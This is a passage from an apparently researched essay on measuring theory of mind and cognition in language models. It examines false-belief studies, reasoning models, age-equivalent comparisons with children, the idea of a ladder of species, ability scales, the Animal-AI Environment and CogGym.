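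With transparent containers, ChatGPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were each right only 18.8% of the time. GPT-4 scored 75% on Kosinski's revised tasks, but his controls were different. His character opens the bag and looks inside, whereas a model reading about a transparent bag has to infer that the character sees the popcorn. GPT-4 might have been failing at that inference, but the comparison is only suggestive because the two studies also asked their questions differently.

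### Finding the step that fails

Pi, Vadaparty and colleagues (2025), in *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, looked for that step by supplying possible missing inferences one at a time. In one of their 14 scenarios, Anna finds a transparent container full of ice cream with a label that reads "jam". She reads the label and is delighted. The model then has to choose whether she loves eating ice cream or jam. Pi and colleagues collected 20 answers per scenario from each model, with these results:

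| Wording of the story | ChatGPT-3.5 correct | GPT-4 correct |
|---|---|---|
| The container is transparent | 22% | 20% |
| The container is "see-through" | 19% | 20% |
| Anyone can see inside the container | 19% | 20% |
| Anna reads the label, then looks at the container | 37% | 40% |
| Anna looks at the container, then reads the label | 33% | 36% |
| Anna looks and recognizes what is inside | 54% | 90% |
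| Anna looks and recognizes what the label says | Not tested | 27% |
| Anna looks and visualizes what is inside | Not tested | 56% |

Guessing would give 50%, so a score of 20% means the models usually chose the item on the label. Explaining transparency in plainer words made no difference, which counts against Kosinski's suggestion. Saying that Anna looked at the container helped somewhat, and saying that she recognized its contents raised GPT-4's score to 90%.

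The last two rows test other explanations for that improvement. The extra sentence might have helped by putting more words between the label and the question, making the label less influential, but a sentence of the same length about recognizing the label raised GPT-4's score only to 27%. Any mention of Anna's mind might also have prompted the model to take her beliefs into account, but "visualizes" raised the score only to 56%. These controls are good but imperfect; for instance, the sentence about the label draws attention to the wrong answer, so it may underestimate the effect of distance.

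The percentages are also less precise than they look. GPT-4's 20% comes from 280 answers, 20 to each of 14 scenarios. If all 280 were independent, the standard error, which measures how much a result is likely to vary by chance, would be the square root of 0.2 × 0.8 / 280, or about 2.4 percentage points. If the 20 answers to a scenario always agreed, there would be only 14 independent observations, and the standard error would be about 11 points. The true figure is somewhere in between. A single scenario, which GPT-4 got right every time with the original wording, supplied 20 of its 57 correct answers.

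Pi and colleagues' significance tests used a statistical model that allowed some scenarios to be easier than others, but did not allow an added sentence to help more in some scenarios than in others. The rise from 20% to 90% is far too large for this limitation to matter, and they report improvement in nearly every scenario. Smaller differences, such as 20% against 27%, are much less secure.

Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, read the study as evidence that many of the errors came from gaps in the models' knowledge of the world, not from a failure to represent beliefs. That reading is probably too generous to the models. Working out what somebody knows from what they can see is part of theory of mind, and the sentence that helped GPT-4 most comes close to stating what Anna knows. The result does show that GPT-4 could use a fact about Anna's mind to answer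 a question about her, but it was much worse at inferring that fact from the scene, a difference that a plain "pass" or "fail" would have hidden.

### Reasoning models

Many newer language models are reasoning models, trained to work through a problem in writing before answering. De Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026), in *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, tested GPT-5, Claude, DeepSeek R1 and Grok 3 mini. Ullman's stories had been public for years, so the researchers wrote a new one for each alteration. They asked two questions about each story and gave half marks for partly correct answers.

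GPT-3.5 had failed five altered versions of the tests, which involved unreadable or misleading labels, trusted friends, a transparent container and a phone call. The reasoning models scored between 8.5 and 10 out of 10 on these. Claude got full marks with its reasoning switched on and 7 with it switched off. In one of the weaker answers, Claude said that a man who had put toys in a shoebox and labelled it "nike shoes" himself would believe it contained shoes. When the researchers asked why, it corrected itself. This looks like a failure of performance more than competence, although being asked "why" may have hinted that the answer was wrong.

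Some of the lost marks had little to do with theory of mind. GPT-5 scored zero on a question about which way a driver who can't read will turn at a road sign, but the story doesn't contain enough information to tell.

All the models did badly on two other alterations. In one, somebody moves a flower from a transparent bag of water to an aquarium while its owner, Adu, is away. GPT-5 got half marks and the other models got zero. In the other, somebody moves the flower from the top of a chest to the top of a suitcase, and every model scored zero. Claude classified this as "a classic false belief task" in its reasoning and concluded that Adu would look on the chest.

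De Haan and colleagues suggest that the models can't picture the scene as people do. A simpler possibility is that the questions are ambiguous. Ullman's version of the second story said that John looked around the room, while the new one says only that Adu came in and didn't know what had happened while he was away. A person might reasonably answer that Adu would go to the chest first, but the study didn't test whether people would. The study also used only one new story for each alteration, and the paper gives no scores for the question about the person who moved the object, which had produced the most revealing of GPT-3.5's errors.

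A larger set of results in the same paper gives more reason for concern. De Haan and colleagues reprint scores that Hyunwoo Kim and colleagues published in 2025, on a reworded collection of stories about moved objects:

| Model | False-belief questions | True-belief questions | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 38.5% | 80.5% | 59.5% |
| o3-mini, low effort | 62.5% | 65.5% | 64.0% |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 90.5% | 38.5% | 64.5% |
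| o3-mini, high effort | 99.5% | 28.5% | 64.0% |
| o1, high effort | 97.0% | 49.0% | 73.0% |

Unlike GPT-4o, OpenAI's o1 and o3-mini are reasoning models. When o3-mini reasoned for longer, it became almost perfect on false-belief questions but much worse on true-belief questions, so its average barely changed. Someone who tested it only on false-belief stories would have concluded that reasoning had nearly perfected its theory of mind. Perhaps it had become more likely to assume that the character was wrong. The pattern isn't universal, since o1's true-belief score rose from 37% to 49% with more reasoning effort. Still, o3-mini's results illustrate Ullman's point about averages and show why Kosinski was right to add true-belief controls.

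### People and models in the same games

Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, had 251 people and 2,099 separate runs of language models each play one of two games in which doing well depends on anticipating an opponent. In the first, the player was an employee who chose whether to work or shirk while an employer, played by a computer program, decided whether to inspect. The program took account of what the player seemed to expect. The second game was rock-paper-scissors against programs that reasoned about the player to different depths.

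GPT-5 earned about as much as people did in the employee game and outperformed them at rock-paper-scissors. These games avoid some of the problems with stories, since an AI model can't pass by recognizing a familiar plot. Sohail and colleagues also compared several mathematical models of how players might choose. In the employee game, the model that best fitted people's choices described a player who anticipates how their own moves will influence the opponent. This comparison gives better evidence about the underlying computation than counting correct answers does, though it still infers the process from the choices.

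Other models earned considerably less than people in the employee game until the researchers told them to predict the opponent's move before choosing. GPT-4.1's score then rose from 18.5 points to 27.8, level with people, and its predictions were better than chance. DeepSeek's score rose from 18.0 to 25.1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash's from 14.2 to 22.4, but accurate predictions don't explain these gains, because DeepSeek's predictions were no better than chance and Gemini's were worse than chance. The instruction may have helped partly by making the models' play less repetitive, since groups that switched more often between working and shirking tended to earn more.

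## Deciding whether results place AI on a human or animal scale

People often sum up an AI system's test score by comparing the system with a child or an animal, as in "GPT-4 has the theory of mind of a six-year-old" or "this program is about as clever as a dog". These comparisons assume that both can be placed on the same scale. That requires a test that measures the same ability in both and a ranking that stays the same from one task to the next. Equal scores must also represent equal ability, so that 75%, for example, represents as much ability in a model as in a child.

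### Age equivalents

An age equivalent is the age at which children typically reach the score that a system obtained. Kosinski reported age equivalents for his false-belief stories in 2023, and Kosinski's 2024 paper gives new ones for the revised stories:

| Model | 2023 preprint | 2024 paper |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3-davinci-002 | 70%, like seven-year-olds | 5%, below three-year-olds |
| GPT-3-davinci-003 (GPT-3.5) | 93%, like nine-year-olds | 20%, below three-year-olds |
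| GPT-4 | Not tested | 75%, like six-year-olds |

The age equivalent of GPT-3-davinci-003 fell by at least six years between the two versions, although the model was the same. GPT-4, a stronger model, received a lower age equivalent than GPT-3-davinci-003 had in 2023.

The revised stories, and then the true-belief controls, had made the test harder. GPT-4 solved 95% of the tasks in their original form, slightly more than the 93% that had put GPT-3-davinci-003 level with nine-year-olds. In 2023 Kosinski took his figures for children from a 2012 study, in which five-year-olds averaged 43%. In 2024 he took them from a meta-analysis, which combined the results of 178 studies. Only the models faced the harder test, because none of those children had heard the new stories or controls.

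Children's and models' scores are also in different units. A child who has to choose between two cupboards will be right half the time by guessing. A model that guessed between two words on all 16 prompts in one of Kosinski's tasks would solve the task about once in 65,536 (2^16) attempts. GPT-3-davinci-003's 20% is therefore far better than guessing, and it is misleading to place the model below three-year-olds because of that score. The children's percentages are also averages over many children, while a model's is an average over 40 tasks. If three-quarters of six-year-olds pass a false-belief test, most of them might pass nearly any such test and the rest might fail nearly all of them. Perhaps no individual six-year-old is much like GPT-4, which solved 90% of the unexpected-contents tasks but only 60% of the unexpected-transfer tasks.

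It is hard to tell whether these ages are too high or too low. The strict scoring pushes them down, and so does the lack of the toys and pictures that, according to Kosinski, usually help children follow the story. But a model has probably read many stories about mistaken characters, which could push the ages up. Researchers can avoid some of this guesswork by comparing models with children on the same tasks. Hu and colleagues mention a 2023 study that compared 11 models with children aged seven to ten on non-literal language and harder false-belief questions, such as what one character thinks another believes.

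Even a perfectly matched test would give an age equivalent only for that test. GPT-4 did far better than adults on the reflection tasks but got most of the questions about transparent containers wrong. When a child scores like a typical six-year-old, we can guess much of what else the child can do, because children's abilities tend to develop together. A model's age equivalent doesn't support such guesses. The figure is still used anyway, and Keller and Eisenmann repeated the comparison between GPT-4 and six-year-olds in July 2026.

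### The difference in experience

A child's age also indicates roughly how much experience the child has had. Frank (2023), in *Bridging the data gap between children and large language models*, estimates that language models receive about 10,000 to 100,000 times as much language as children.

His upper estimate is that a child hears about a million words a month, or 60 million by the age of five. Children who hear little language may get a tenth of that. OpenAI trained GPT-3 on about 500 billion tokens, roughly 8,000 times the higher figure for a five-year-old and 80,000 times the lower one. Tokens include punctuation and parts of words, so the true ratios are somewhat smaller. At a million words a month, a child would need about 40,000 years to hear as much. A 20-year-old who reads constantly might reach 400 million words, less than a thousandth of GPT-3's total.

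Frank considers three explanations for how children learn language from so little data. Evolution may have prepared their brains to learn about objects and other people. Children can also see, hear and touch the things that words refer to. And they learn much of their language in conversation, often from adults who simplify it for them. Frank adds that part of the apparent gap may come from testing, since researchers tend to give children simple tasks with plenty of help but give models complicated ones.

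The data gap is a strong reason not to describe a model as having "developed" to the level of a six-year-old, but a weaker reason not to compare what the two can do now. If a model matched six-year-olds on a fair test of theory of mind, the result would still count despite the amount of text it was trained on, though that much text would make shortcuts more likely and good controls more important. Researchers who want to compare learning itself can hold the amount of data constant. In the BabyLM challenge, which Frank recommends as a start, entrants train models on only 10 million or 100 million words.

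### Equal scores and different methods

The same test can measure different abilities in different participants. Mitchell's group, for example, gave people and models the same coloured-grid puzzles from ConceptARC, a simpler relative of Chollet's puzzles in which each item tests one basic concept, such as "inside and outside". Even when their grids were correct, the models stated the intended rule about 70% of the time, compared with 90% for people.

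The models' other rules suggest where the two methods differ. People saw colours, but the models received each grid as rows of digits, such as 3 for green and 8 for light blue. In one puzzle about horizontal and vertical shapes, people nearly always described their direction, and so did Claude. OpenAI's o3 ignored direction and gave a rule that didn't fit the examples but happened to produce the correct grid. Google's Gemini used numerical properties of the digits, which people could not have done. Mitchell reports that the models' stated rules almost always matched the grids they produced, which makes it more likely that the rules describe how the models reached their answers.

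When the group gave the models pictures instead of digits, their scores fell sharply, but they sometimes still stated the right rule. They had trouble with details such as the number of rows in the grid. Counting correct grids could therefore overstate a model's grasp of a concept in one format and understate it in the other. A ranking of people and models by correct grids alone would change with the format, even if their grasp of the concepts stayed the same.

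### How weights can decide the order

Even if researchers could solve all these problems for each task, they would still have to combine results across tasks to rank two participants overall, and the order can depend on how they do it.

Take an invented example in which a model scores 0.40 on finding hidden objects and 0.95 on answering questions about a story. An animal scores 0.80 on the first task and 0 on the second. If the first task has weight *w* and the second has the remaining weight, 1 − *w*, the totals are:

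- Model: 0.40*w* + 0.95(1 − *w*) = 0.95 − 0.55*w*
- Animal: 0.80*w*

With equal weights, the model leads 0.675 to 0.40. The totals are equal when 0.95 = 1.35*w*, where *w* is the first task's weight, so the animal leads once that weight passes about 0.70. At a weight of 0.80, the animal leads 0.64 to 0.51.

How much weight each task should get depends on what the ranking is for, so more accurate measurements of the two participants wouldn't tell us. Somebody who wants a search-and-rescue robot would reasonably choose different weights from somebody who wants a reading tutor. The choice of weights can change the ranking unless one participant is at least as good as the other on every task, which is unlikely when they are as different as a language model and a crow. The animal's score of zero is also questionable, because an animal that can't understand the questions hasn't really taken the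 test.

### Objections to a ladder of species

Comparative psychologists have argued about ranking for much longer than AI researchers have. In 1969 William Hodos and C. B. G. Campbell criticized their colleagues for arranging living animals in a series that rose towards humans, as if a fish, a rat and a monkey were stages of a single development. Evolution branches like a tree. A living fish isn't an ancestor of a living rat, and both have been evolving for the same length of time since their lines separated.

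Abilities often don't rise together from one species to the next, so a ladder is not a convenient summary of them. *Old and New Approaches to Animal Cognition* (Bräuer, Hanus and colleagues, 2020), a review of 40 years of research, rejects the idea that cognition comes as a single package of skills like the human one. According to *More Than One Cognition*, a summary of the review by the Max Planck Institute for the Science of Human History, chimpanzees, dogs and New Caledonian crows are each highly sophisticated in one area and poor in others that researchers had expected to go with it. The review also discusses species that outperform people at navigation, delayed gratification or statistical reasoning. A test battery based on human strengths would leave out many of these abilities or give them little weight.

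Some of the field has moved in this direction. *Selection shapes diverse animal minds* (2025) describes a shift towards treating each lineage as its own endpoint, and away from searching other species for a hierarchy of "basic" to "complex" human-like processes.

Researchers can still compare particular abilities, even between distant species. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes evidence that western scrub jays remember what food they hid, where and when, and don't go back for a worm once it would have spoiled. Cuttlefish also seem to keep track of what they ate, where and when, although their ancestors separated from those of birds more than 550 million years ago. Researchers can ask whether the two have a similar kind of memory without deciding whether a cuttlefish ranks above or below a jay.

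The objection to using humans as the standard is weaker for language models than for animals. A crow has no reason to be good at human tasks, but developers train language models on human writing, largely so that they can do human work, so users often need a comparison with humans. The objection to treating cognition as one package is at least as strong for language models as for animals, because training doesn't have to produce abilities in the order or combinations found in people.

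### Scales based on task demands

The best case for a common scale starts by rating the tasks instead of the participants. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) rates the demands of each test question on 18 scales. Eleven cover broad abilities such as logical reasoning, and five cover areas of knowledge. The other two measure how unusual a question is and how much material it contains, because a familiar question can be easy and a long one hard for reasons unrelated to the ability being tested. *Nature* published the work in April 2026.

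Each scale has written descriptions of its levels, from 0 to 5 and above. A classic false-belief task might be at level 4 for understanding minds and level 0 for quantitative reasoning. A language model uses the descriptions to rate thousands of questions, and the researchers check that its ratings agree with people's. They then test an AI system and work out its ability level on each scale from how its success changes as the demands rise. A system with levels of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four scales should fail a question that demands 0, 4, 1 and 0, because its second ability is too low.

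Zhou and colleagues' levels avoid some of the trouble with age equivalents. A score of 80% on a benchmark depends on how hard the questions are, and an age equivalent depends on which children took which test. The levels do not depend on how other systems perform, so a new model can't change the levels of existing ones. The ratings also helped predict whether 15 language models would answer particular questions correctly, including questions from unfamiliar benchmarks, where they worked better than the alternatives the researchers tried. This is evidence that the levels capture something about the models, and neither of Kosinski's age equivalents has comparable support.

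In principle, the approach could extend to other species. The team suggests in its *ADELE technical blog* that all cognitive tasks may draw on a moderate number of basic capabilities that exist to different degrees in humans, animals and machines. It credits the idea to José Hernández-Orallo, a co-author of the paper who wrote the 2017 book *The Measure of All Minds*. But the researchers demonstrate the method on language models and chose scales to suit them, dropping auditory processing, for instance, because it didn't apply. Testing other species would presumably require additional scales, such as one for smell in dogs.

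A harder problem is that the same question may make different demands on different participants. Judging what Anna believes about a transparent container of ice cream seems to require no more theory of mind than an ordinary false-belief story, and arguably less, but GPT-4 did much worse on it. The scale for unusual questions might explain some of this difference. If it didn't, the level for understanding minds would mean different things for people and for GPT-4.

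Even if the scales worked for everyone, they would give each participant 18 levels, and combining those into one position would require weighting them. So in practice, the strongest version of a common scale produces a profile of levels.

### Separate profiles

*Bringing Comparative Cognition To Computers* (Voudouris, Cheke and Schulz, 2025) starts from the view that cognition can arise in systems with very different structures. It calls on researchers to examine both the similarities and the differences between AI systems, people and animals, and to test the explanations for each. The natural way to report such work is with a separate profile for each system, showing how well it does on each ability and when it fails.

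A profile keeps information that a single rank loses. In the invented example, it would show that the animal is better at finding hidden objects and the model is better with stories, which stays true whatever weights anyone chooses. It can also record that a model gets the right grid for the wrong reason. However, a profile doesn't show which participant is more intelligent. People choosing a system for a job will still need to weigh its strengths, but they can state the weights openly and choose them for that job.

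Profiles still depend on fair tests. An entry for object permanence means little if dogs failed because the container distracted them, or if an AI system failed because it couldn't read the image. The measure and the units for each ability also have to match.

### Direct comparisons in the Animal-AI Environment

The most obvious way to match testing conditions is to give every participant the same task. *The Animal-AI Environment* (2019) introduced a virtual arena for this purpose, with tests inspired by animal experiments. A later paper, also called *The Animal-AI Environment* (2025), describes an expanded version in which either a computer program or a human player can control the figure in the arena.

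The developers used the arena for a competition called the Animal-AI Olympics. Entrants had to build programs that could handle unseen tests from ten categories of animal cognition. *Direct Human-AI Comparison in the Animal-AI Environment* (Voudouris, Crosby and colleagues, 2022) then compared people with AI systems in the same arena. According to *Articulated Animal AI* (2024), the best programs from the competition did significantly worse than a child on everything except food retrieval, internal modelling and numerosity.

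This is a better comparison than Kosinski's because it uses a shared set of tasks, and its result is a small profile. But it is old and concerns programs built to move around a simulated arena, so it doesn't show how current language models would do. This time the children had the advantage in experience, because they had spent years handling real objects, while entrants to the competition had to invent enough practice tests to train their programs.

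The comparison included no animals, despite its name. The arena's design is based on animal experiments, but a real crow or dog would have been tested on a different apparatus, with real food, and would have used its own senses.

### CogGym

In *COGGYM*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared people and language models on a much larger scale. They converted 258 experiments from 100 papers into a common format, so that models got the same instructions, materials and answer options as the original participants. They tested 50 models released between April 2024 and April 2026. The experiments are about common sense, including physical reasoning, theory of mind and moral judgment, and many have no correct answer. A typical question might be how much blame each person deserves for an accident.

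CogGym therefore measures how closely models resemble people, not how well they perform. For each item, the researchers average the people's answers and the model's answers over ten runs. They then calculate R², the squared correlation between the two sets of averages, which is 1 when one set predicts the other perfectly. To see how high a model could reasonably score, they also measured how well half of the people predicted the other half:

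| Materials | Best model's R² | Agreement between halves of the human sample |
|---|---|---|
| Text | 0.59 | 0.93 |
| Images | 0.58 | 0.95 |
| Video | 0.43 | 0.92 |

The human figures come from only the 179 experiments with enough individual data, so the columns don't cover exactly the same experiments. In a smaller but more exact check, the researchers repeated 15 experiments with 521 new participants, whose answers matched the original ones with an average R² of 0.84, compared with 0.62 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. The difference is smaller here but still substantial, and unreliable experiments can't fully explain it.

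R² is based on correlation, so it also ignores constant differences. If a model gave everyone exactly 20 points more blame than people did, its R² would still be 1. Wu and colleagues therefore also compared the full spread of answers, using a measure where 0 is a perfect match. The best model scored 0.10 on text, while two halves of the human sample scored 0.05 when compared with each other.

A model could have a low R² because it is more accurate than people, so a low R² doesn't place it below them. The researchers found no sign of this in the 11 experiments whose papers reported accuracy. People averaged 79% and Gemini 73%, a difference that wasn't statistically significant, and Gemini resembled people more in experiments where its accuracy was higher relative to theirs. These results can't settle the question for the other 247 experiments, most of which ask for judgments with no right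 or wrong answer.

Results vary widely around the averages. Gemini matched people almost perfectly in some experiments and hardly at all in others, sometimes within a single paper. Even "theory of mind" or "causal reasoning" may therefore be too broad for one entry in a profile. Wu and colleagues suggest asking in what ways a model is human-like instead of how human-like it is.

CogGym, the ConceptARC study and Kosinski's study don't include animals either. The work on transitive inference in GPT-4o did refer to results from pigeons and macaques, but they came from earlier experiments with other materials. Anyone who says that a current AI system is at the level of a dog is therefore comparing results from different tests. A direct comparison could begin with one ability, such as keeping track of hidden objects. Researchers would need virtual and physical versions of the same task, both with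 a control for the distracting container. They could then compare which changes to the task caused the dogs and the AI system to fail.
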